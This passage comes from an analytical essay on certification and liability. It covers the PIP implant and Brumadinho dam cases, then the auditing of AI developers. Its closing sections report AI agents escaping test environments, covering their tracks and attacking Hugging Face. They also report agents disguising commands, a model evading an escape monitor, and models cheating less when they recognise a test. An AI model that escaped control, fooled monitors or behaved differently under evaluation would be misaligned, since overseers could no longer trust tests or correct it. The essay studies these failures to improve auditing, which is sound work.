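TÜV Rheinland reasonably objected that comparing purchases with production is difficult. PIP bought many raw materials, including seven other gels from Nusil, and made several types of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it each implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody does this without a reason to suspect that particular material.

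This argument is much less convincing for a year in which PIP bought no gel than it would be if PIP had bought somewhat too little. Old stock might explain one year without purchases, but purchases had been falling since 2002 while production rose steeply. An auditor could have noticed the gap with simple arithmetic and asked PIP to explain it.

In the Paris case, reported in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the judges relied on other warning signs as well. The auditors had repeatedly found significant departures from the approved system in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints and reports of harm to patients. They had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. Yet they played down their findings and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

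Staff of TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company of the notified body, took part in nearly all the audits. The French company had dealt with PIP since 1997 and also managed the commercial side of this client-pays arrangement, including setting the notified body's fee. The judges found that it had grown steadily closer to PIP.

TÜV Rheinland replied that some of the faults were trivial, such as poorly labelled cardboard boxes and leaflets that might not be available in every EU language, and that PIP had corrected all of them. The Paris judges thought that checking each correction separately did not excuse TÜV Rheinland for missing the pattern. They have a point about the faults in sterilisation and complaints, which are directly relevant to an implant's safety, although neither suggested that PIP had changed the gel.

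In its defence, TÜV Rheinland cited a report by French health authorities. According to the report, the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants was around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers', and rose only at the end of 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to decide the point. If the figures are right, anyone who waited for injuries to reveal the fraud would have waited about seven years.

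### Where the claims stand

The Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but quashed parts of the rulings because of the dates they set for the start of its liability. The Aix court had made it liable for implants sold since April 2001, more than a year before the fraud started. The Paris court had made it liable only from September 2006, although the court itself said the records already looked wrong in 2004. The Cour de cassation also overturned the Versailles decision against the women in Sweden. All of the cases went to the appeal court in Lyon, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

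As of late 2026, the fault is settled in France for the claimants in the Aix case, but no known Lyon judgment has set what TÜV Rheinland must pay them. Any such judgment could go back to the Cour de cassation. A ruling in Aix a few months before the 2023 decisions gives some idea of the amounts. It awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, or €16,555 on average, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If a large share of the 400,000 women could claim that much, the total would be billions of euros.

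The French and German courts judged the same certifier under the same directive. They disagreed on some of the law. For example, the French judges accepted that the CE mark gives patients reason to trust a product, while the German judges largely did not. But the difference in evidence was probably decisive. The French courts could use a criminal investigation that had reconstructed PIP's purchases year by year, and Schmitt did not submit equivalent evidence to the German courts in time. Without such evidence, a court may easily take an auditor's regular visits and clean reports to mean that the manufacturer was complying.

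### Victim and negligent at once

After the scandal broke, TÜV Rheinland filed its own complaint, and it was counted among the victims in the criminal case against PIP's managers. The criminal court in Marseille accepted in 2013 that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland. The appeal court agreed in 2016, and the finding became final in 2018.

TÜV Rheinland often cites this in its defence. Its lawyer adds, in TÜV Rheinland's *Information über Entscheidung in Berufungsverfahren in Paris Frankreich im Zusammenhang mit Brustimplantaten*, that uncovering fraud is not a notified body's task. The criminal courts had to decide whether PIP lied to its certifier, which it plainly did, while the civil courts had to decide whether a careful certifier would have believed the lie. A certifier can be both deceived and negligent. Wirecard deceived EY, for example, but the German audit regulator still considered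 EY grossly negligent.

As with Unaoil and its clients, the certificate was more useful to the clinics and distributors that bought the implants than to PIP itself. These buyers had no access to the factory and could reasonably treat the CE mark as a sign that someone competent had inspected it. French judges treated some distributors as victims too and awarded them compensation.

### Unannounced visits and product samples

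The EU replaced the old directive with the Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745). *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux* (Wery, 2017) presents the regulation as the outcome of five years' work and a response to the implant scandal. The European Commission had already recommended unannounced visits in 2013, but the recommendation was not binding. After the Schmitt ruling, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether notified bodies still needed to make them.

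The Regulation, as adopted, settled this by turning several of the old directive's powers into duties. Notified bodies must audit the manufacturer's quality system at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also visit unannounced, on a schedule they keep from the manufacturer, and test a sample of devices or production-line material against the approved design. No lead auditor may audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

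For class III devices, the auditor must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished products. TÜV Rheinland had called this comparison too complicated to expect of an auditor who had no grounds for suspicion.

These rules would probably have caught PIP, though perhaps not quickly. The fraud lasted more than seven years, so there would have been at least one unannounced visit during that time, but it could have come as late as 2007. The annual comparison of purchases with production might have raised suspicions in November 2004. A manufacturer that knew about the check could also have faked orders for Nusil gel, but a phone call to Nusil could have exposed them.

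The stricter system took effect slowly. Notified bodies had to qualify again under tougher criteria, and manufacturers had to have devices already on sale recertified. Certificates issued under the old directive were due to expire by May 2024. By early 2023, the notified bodies clearly could not finish in time, and hospitals might have run short of sound devices because their certificates had expired. The EU therefore extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including breast implants, and to the end of 2028 for others, on condition that manufacturers had applied for recertification.

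A manufacturer could therefore still be selling class III implants under an old certificate more than ten years after the EU adopted the new rules. The alternative was to take products off the market, even if nothing was wrong with them, because there were too few auditors to examine them.

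## Brumadinho: a dam certified stable before it collapsed

TÜV Rheinland could say that PIP had tricked it. TÜV SÜD, a separate German testing group, has a weaker defence over the dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, because its own engineers calculated the worrying figure and then declared the dam stable.

The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, and held tailings, the wet, sandy waste left over from extracting ore. It was about 86 metres high and had received no new waste since 2016. At lunchtime on 25 January 2019, its face gave way within seconds, and nearly 10 million cubic metres of mud poured down the valley, burying the mine's offices and dining hall, then parts of the countryside below. The collapse killed 270 people, most of them Vale's employees and contractors. The victims' association counts 272 because two of the women killed were pregnant, according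 to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações* (2026).

TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had signed stability declarations for the dam on 13 June and 26 September 2018. Mine owners had to file such declarations regularly with the mining regulator. In its first statements after the collapse, Vale cited both in its defence.

### A factor of safety of 1.09

Engineers describe a slope's stability with a factor of safety, the slope's available strength divided by the strength required to stop it sliding. At 1.0 the slope is on the point of failing, and at 1.3 it has 30% more strength than required.

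The margin is there because engineers can only estimate the dam's strength from a limited number of samples and field tests. If the true strength is 10% lower than the estimate, a calculated factor of 1.3 is really 1.17 and the dam stands, but a calculated factor of 1.09 is really 0.98, which is below the 1.0 the dam needs to stand.

The answer also depends on what the engineers assume about drainage. If the load on wet tailings changes slowly, water drains out and the grains stay pressed together. If it changes too fast for the water to drain, the water pressure rises and the grains can lose contact, so that a solid-looking slope flows like a liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction, and a panel of experts hired by Vale's lawyers later concluded that it destroyed the dam. Vale's dam was especially vulnerable to liquefaction because it was built by the upstream method, in which each new section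 of wall sits partly on tailings deposited earlier.

In 2018, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for the undrained case, the one relevant to liquefaction. The year before, a panel of outside specialists had advised Vale to require at least 1.3.

TÜV SÜD could still certify the dam because the Brazilian engineering standard set a minimum safety factor of 1.5 only for drained conditions and left the undrained minimum to the engineer's judgement. According to Brazilian prosecutors, TÜV SÜD's engineers found support in the academic literature for a minimum of 1.05, which the dam passed. The regulator made 1.3 a binding minimum only after the collapse.

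*270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (Knauth, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD has consistently said its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. That may well be right, but if the law leaves the pass mark to the auditor, compliance is little evidence that the auditor chose a sensible one. Readers could not judge this from the declaration, since a dam with a safety factor of 1.09 and one with a safety factor of 1.9 would both have been declared "stable".

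### The consultant who would not sign

Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy working on the dam alongside TÜV SÜD, had already given Vale a similar figure. It calculated an undrained safety factor of 1.06 in 2017. According to prosecutors, Vale wanted the analysis redone on a different basis, the Potamos engineer refused, and TÜV SÜD continued without Potamos.

The two results, 1.06 and 1.09, are practically the same, so Vale's change of consultant produced no evidence of a stronger dam. The new auditor was willing to accept a lower minimum, which Potamos's figure would also have met.

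In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues by email that the dam would probably fail to reach a safety factor of 1.3. Strictly speaking, he wrote, they could then not sign the stability declaration, and the mine would have to stop work immediately. He expected Vale to pressure them, as always, by asking whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse he told police that a Vale manager had asked him roughly that question in a meeting. He took it as a threat that TÜV SÜD would lose the contract.

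An engineer under arrest has an obvious reason to say that the client forced him, so his statement to the police warrants some caution. The email is much better evidence, since he wrote it eight months before anyone died.

TÜV SÜD also sold Vale other engineering services for its dams, so refusing to certify could have cost it more than the fee for one inspection. This is the client-pays problem in one of its worst forms. The May email shows that one of its auditors knew the honest answer and was already wondering whether the firm would give it.

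### What else Vale knew

TÜV SÜD's report did recommend lowering the water level in the dam and avoiding vibrations, such as those from nearby blasting and heavy vehicles. Vale had started installing deep horizontal drains, but on 11 June 2018, two days before the first declaration, drilling for one caused a leak and Vale stopped the work. When the dam failed, Vale still had not found another way to lower the water quickly.

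In October 2018 Vale's own geotechnical staff put the dam in an "attention zone" with nine others. Reuters, which saw the internal document in February 2019, reported that Vale had estimated the chance of collapse at twice the maximum its guidelines allowed, and the death toll if the dam did collapse at more than 100. Vale replied that the classification did not mean the dam was in imminent danger.

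That reply is partly right. An estimated one in 5,000 chance of failure per year is not a prediction that the dam will fail by January. The panel hired by Vale's lawyers also found that the instruments had shown no obvious sign of distress before the collapse. But Vale did not need to know when the dam would fail to see that people should not be eating lunch directly below it. Stability certificates don't cover where a company puts its buildings, but Vale's own emergency plan had mapped where the mud would go, and the offices and dining hall were in its path.

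### Homicide charges against both sides

In January 2020, Minas Gerais state prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, where the 16 face charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes. Under Brazilian law, intent includes knowingly accepting the risk of a death, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone wanted the dam to collapse. The two companies face only the environmental charges, because Brazil does not prosecute companies for homicide.

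Brazilian prosecutors have been unusually severe with the certifier. They treat the people who signed the certificate as participants in the same crime as the people who asked for it, whereas French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as PIP's victim.

The trial began in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by a Berlin human rights group that supports the victims. Seven years after the collapse, the defendants were still disputing whether there should be one at all:

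- Fábio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time, had persuaded an appeal court to drop the cases against him in 2024. On 2 June 2026 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) reopened them by a majority. As Estado de Minas reports, it found minimal signs of his responsibility and a sufficient description of what he was supposed to have done, which is enough for a trial and far short of a finding of guilt.
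- One Vale engineer and three from TÜV SÜD also asked the STJ to end the prosecution. The court was due to start on their appeals on 16 June, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*. No outcome is known.
- On 2 December Schvartsman asked Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, to overturn the STJ's decision and stop both cases, as Pedroso de Campos (2026), in *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*, reports.

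Nobody has been convicted. In Brazil, juries try intentional killings, but only after a judge has heard the evidence and decided that it justifies a jury trial.

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019. They had not decided by December 2026 whether to charge him, and ECCHR warns that the time limit expires in January 2029.

### The SEC: a certificate as a misleading statement

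Vale's shares also traded in New York, so the American securities regulator could bring its own case. In its April 2022 complaint, the SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016, obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates and misled local governments, communities and investors. Vale had told investors that all of its dams were certified stable. When the Brumadinho dam collapsed, the company lost more than $4 billion in market value.

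The complaint alleged that Vale obtained certificates it should not have had by using laboratory data it knew to be unreliable, keeping important information from its auditors, and removing auditors who threatened its ability to obtain declarations. If Vale did withhold information, TÜV SÜD also lacked some of the facts, although it almost certainly knew about the safety factor of 1.09 that it had calculated itself.

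Vale denied the allegations and promised to defend itself vigorously, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022). Eleven months later it agreed to pay a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, subject to a judge's approval (SEC, 2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied the claims it settled, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of all claims that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent. NYU SEED, a university database of securities cases, lists the case as resolved on 28 March 2023.

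So the settlement does not establish that Vale knew its certificates were worthless. The SEC had also relied on two provisions of the Securities Act that require only carelessness, and a company can settle under those without conceding anything about what its managers believed. The settlement was also small, at about 1.4% of the lost market value, and Vale had already agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in reparations in Brazil.

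The theory of the case is still useful. Under it, Vale could not defend itself by showing that each declaration existed and bore an engineer's signature. Telling people that a dam is certified implies that the speaker knows of no good reason to distrust the certificate, so a company that does know of one can mislead them with a genuine document.

### The claims in Munich

About 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. The case has lasted over five years, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). The regional court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one. It has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable.

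One dispute is whether the German parent is liable for a declaration by its Brazilian subsidiary. The claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says that the Brazilian staff presented their doubts to the German engineer and that the decision to certify followed immediately. Knauth reports that the first witness, one of the Brazilian staff, testified on 2 December that colleagues had seen the German engineer as a kind of superior. TÜV SÜD's lawyers declined to comment at the hearing.

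The claimants also have to show that the declaration made a difference. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign it, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine (Schebitz, 2026, *Dammbruch Brumadinho*). TÜV SÜD might reply that Vale would have found another firm to sign, which is plausible given what happened to Potamos.

Events two weeks after the collapse support the claimants. Another consultancy, Walm, refused to certify the stability of a Vale dam at the Gongo Soco mine, and about 500 people living below it had to leave their homes. Everyone was far more nervous by then, so a similar refusal at Brumadinho in September 2018 might have prompted a weaker response. But in an email in May 2018, the engineer already assumed that refusing would stop work at the mine, and most of the people who died were there to work.

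### When the company holds contrary data

If Brazil had a failure-to-prevent offence, Vale could offer the September declaration as proof of reasonable precautions. The declaration would be genuine, recent and signed by qualified engineers from a well-known firm. Unlike some certificates in the earlier cases, it would also cover the thing at issue, in this case the dam that collapsed.

The certificate would prove very little about Vale's precautions, because Vale had more information than the certificate contained. It had the safety factor of 1.06 calculated by Potamos, its specialists' advice to require 1.3, its own estimate of the risk and a full copy of TÜV SÜD's report. A court judging Vale's precautions should ask what a careful company would have done with all of that information, even though the dam was eventually certified stable.

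The replacement of Potamos weakens the declaration further. If a competent auditor has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a particular unsafe dam, an owner who has to accept the first answer gets a certificate 30% of the time. If the owner can dismiss an auditor who refuses and try another, the chance rises to 51% with two auditors and 66% with three, provided each decides independently. An auditor who knows why the last one left will probably be more willing to approve the dam, which would raise the chance further.

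Someone reading a certificate sees only the auditor who signed it. A company that wants credit for a certificate should therefore have to name every auditor it consulted on the same question, disclose what each found, and explain why any of them left. The explanation may be a good one, since engineers disagree about methods and some consultants are slow, expensive or wrong. If the dam's owner believed Potamos had made a mistake, it could have sent both analyses to a third expert chosen by neither side, or asked the regulator to decide.

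Such a rule might lead companies to commission fewer safety studies, since an unfavourable one could lead to their conviction. The burden of proof limits this risk, because a company that never studied its dam would struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable. The safety factor of 1.06 that Potamos calculated could even have helped Vale, as a critical evaluation can in Chile, if Vale had moved the canteen and kept people out of the mud's path until the factor reached 1.3.

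AI developers will often be in Vale's position, because they test their models before any outsider does. If a developer's staff had seen a model break out of a test environment in March, an outside auditor's clean evaluation in April would not entitle the developer to disregard the escape. A court would want to know whether the auditor knew about it.

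## What auditors of AI developers can examine

Several leading AI companies could already show a court a third-party certificate. According to the think tank CEPA, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of the anti-bribery standard ISO 37001. A certified organisation has a lot of freedom to choose its controls. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one checks every test environment for a route to the internet and the other does not check because it has decided that the risk is too small.

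Like the certificate for PIP's quality system, this certificate covers the process and not the product. CEPA notes that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Certificates also vary in scope. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the consultancy BDO, says that companies choose which services to include, and that only some include their own internal use of AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, which a certificate for customer products might not cover.

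Anyone relying on a certificate should also check who issued it. A separate standard, described in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for certifiers. UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in November 2025, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports. Some firms disclose that they lack accreditation. Linford & Company, for example, warns in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that any certificate it issued under its scheme would not yet be accredited.

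### Testing the models

Technical evaluators test what a model does when someone tries to make it misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well their safeguards work, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

In December 2025 AISI reported that its testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A jury would learn more about a developer's safeguards from these test results than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although it would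 still learn little about how the company makes decisions.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had deeper access to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer that had contributed to the report could hardly argue in court that such an escape was unforeseeable.

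### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining the two approaches. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

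Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and would benefit if audits became more common. But they also criticise existing assessments. They say most evaluators have only the access an ordinary user has, work under confidential contracts, and pay little attention to how the company is run.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They also want them to examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the developer. They call this an "abstraction error", and describe several ways it can happen:

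- The public chatbot is well controlled, but staff use a research model with wider permissions that the auditor never sees.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company then gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but carries out harmful tasks when software lets it take many steps in a row.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without any safeguards.

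An audit of this kind would include models that only the developer's own staff use. The auditors would need to query several versions of a model, including some with the safeguards switched off, to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. For deeper audits, they would also need the model's weights. They would read the company's incident reports, risk assessments and records of decisions, and interview its staff. Records of how the company used its computing power could reveal an undisclosed large model.

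### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The dates are their January 2026 estimates of when each level could become practical, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Practical from |
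|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
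| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery | Possibly late 2027 |

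At AAL-1, auditors test one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. Like accountants giving limited assurance, they report what they did not find. For example, they might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

At AAL-2, auditors gather their own evidence. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read its release checklists, interview staff, and check that the system they are testing is the one in use. They could then confirm that the developer followed its own release conditions for a particular model. This makes an AAL-2 audit much more useful for a procedures defence than an AAL-1 audit, which provides very little evidence of whether anyone followed the procedures.

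AAL-3 auditors would have full access to the models and authority to continuously monitor the company's major decisions and investigate anything that worried them. Under AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering, on the assumption that the developer might be trying to cheat.

As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

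Auditors at both of these levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, as Unaoil, Wirecard and PIP deceived theirs. A court should therefore not treat an audit at either level as strong evidence that the developer was honest.

The levels also have no known error rates. Brundage and colleagues sensibly rank them by how much the auditors check for themselves, but nobody has done enough of these audits to know how often an AAL-2 auditor would approve a developer with inadequate procedures.

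### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

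The investigators had unusually good access. They read messages the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the models' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The first visit was meant to last two days and cover about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out how incomplete these records were, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much broader set.

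They still could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and restricted. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from the company. OpenAI also set the range of dates they could investigate.

The agreed scope is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the report in court. It excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but a defence based on adequate procedures would depend on what OpenAI had done to prevent that behaviour.

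METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. It estimates that it spent about $400,000 of them, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the resources for the inquiry into its own agents. The credits are a weaker reason for leniency than the fees Enron paid Andersen, since METR could not spend them on salaries. But the team could not have got through so much material in six days without them.

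METR also depends on developers' goodwill for access. It admits that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission is much more candid than a standard audit opinion, but it shows that an auditor can feel pressure from a client that pays no fee.

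OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

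The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of records. The investigators didn't notice these agents lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie.

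### What auditors can check well

Even in those conditions, the investigators could test whether OpenAI's records were reasonably complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Another team could repeat this test, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings.

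Auditors can get similarly definite answers to many other questions about a developer's procedures, such as whether the required people approved a model before its release, whether they saw the test results before approving it, and whether those results match the original data. Another is whether an employee without permission can copy the weights. Security auditors have long experience with questions like that one, and can hire penetration testers, who try to break in.

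Auditors can also check whether a test environment is sealed by trying to reach the internet from inside it. This tests how the control operates, which Airbus's certificate of design did not do. Such a check might have caught the misconfiguration that connected Anthropic's models to the internet during several cybersecurity tests.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems before the auditor examines anything. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. While collecting records for METR in August, it found transcripts that the first search had missed, which included a fourth intrusion. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

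However, records can be unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had disguised some of the commands they were running. The examples were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor of an AI developer has to consider that the model may have falsified the evidence, even if the company is honest.

### How long an audit stays valid

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate follows a three-year cycle, according to the online guide *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026). That may be reasonable for a company's committees and policies, which change slowly. But conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn, because the developer may update the model, its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use.

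Safeguards can also weaken without anybody changing them. In tests published in December 2026, AISI asked models to try to escape from a simulated test environment while a program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts in the least protected setup, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier.

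凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, adds that the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and that the developer's usual safeguards were off. The result therefore does not estimate how often the model would escape in normal use. It does show that an auditor could have correctly reported in the spring that a monitor caught most escapes, but that the same finding could be wrong for the next model.

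Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and that it lapse or go under review when one of them changes materially. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after a release or serious incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new review.

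To rely on an earlier evaluation in court, a developer would have to show that the evaluators tested the same model with the same tools and safeguards, or explain why any differences did not matter.

### Who controls the access

Most outside evaluators can examine only what the developer agrees to show them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although similar American organisations had received access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release later that autumn.

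A developer can have innocent reasons for refusing an auditor access. Developers have to protect their trade secrets, and the weights of a powerful model would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Export controls may also restrict what foreigners can see. In June the United States temporarily used them to stop foreign users from accessing Mythos 5.

Brundage and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these concerns by letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. If a developer still refuses without a good reason, they want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as accountants do when a client withholds evidence. This works only if someone requires an audit. A developer may never invite back an evaluator who has no right of access, and it can replace one who asks awkward questions, as Vale replaced Potamos.

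### Few agreed pass marks

An auditor can measure fairly well how often a monitor catches a model's attempts to escape, but no accepted standard specifies whether a given rate, such as 85%, is good enough. Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that was both universally accepted and detailed enough to audit against. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it still hopes to establish best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards.

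On most questions, AI auditors can set their own pass mark as freely as TÜV SÜD could at Brumadinho. They can instead check whether a developer has kept its own promises, which is useful and much less subjective. But a developer that promises little will then pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

An auditor who reports the 85% figure and explains the test at least lets a court hear other experts on whether it was enough.

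### Models that recognise a test

Before each audit, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone. An AI model may behave better during a test even if its developer has hidden nothing, because the model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). When a model suspects a test this often, the results contain very little evidence of how it acts when it does not. It could still act exactly the same in real use, so the 96% figure does not show that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

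Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it examined transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. It found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a significant choice in 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

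A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days with a single task and calls it very tentative. If the result held more widely, an auditor whose tests were easy to recognise would report about a fifth of the cheating that occurred when the model had no such sign of a test.

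Auditors can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

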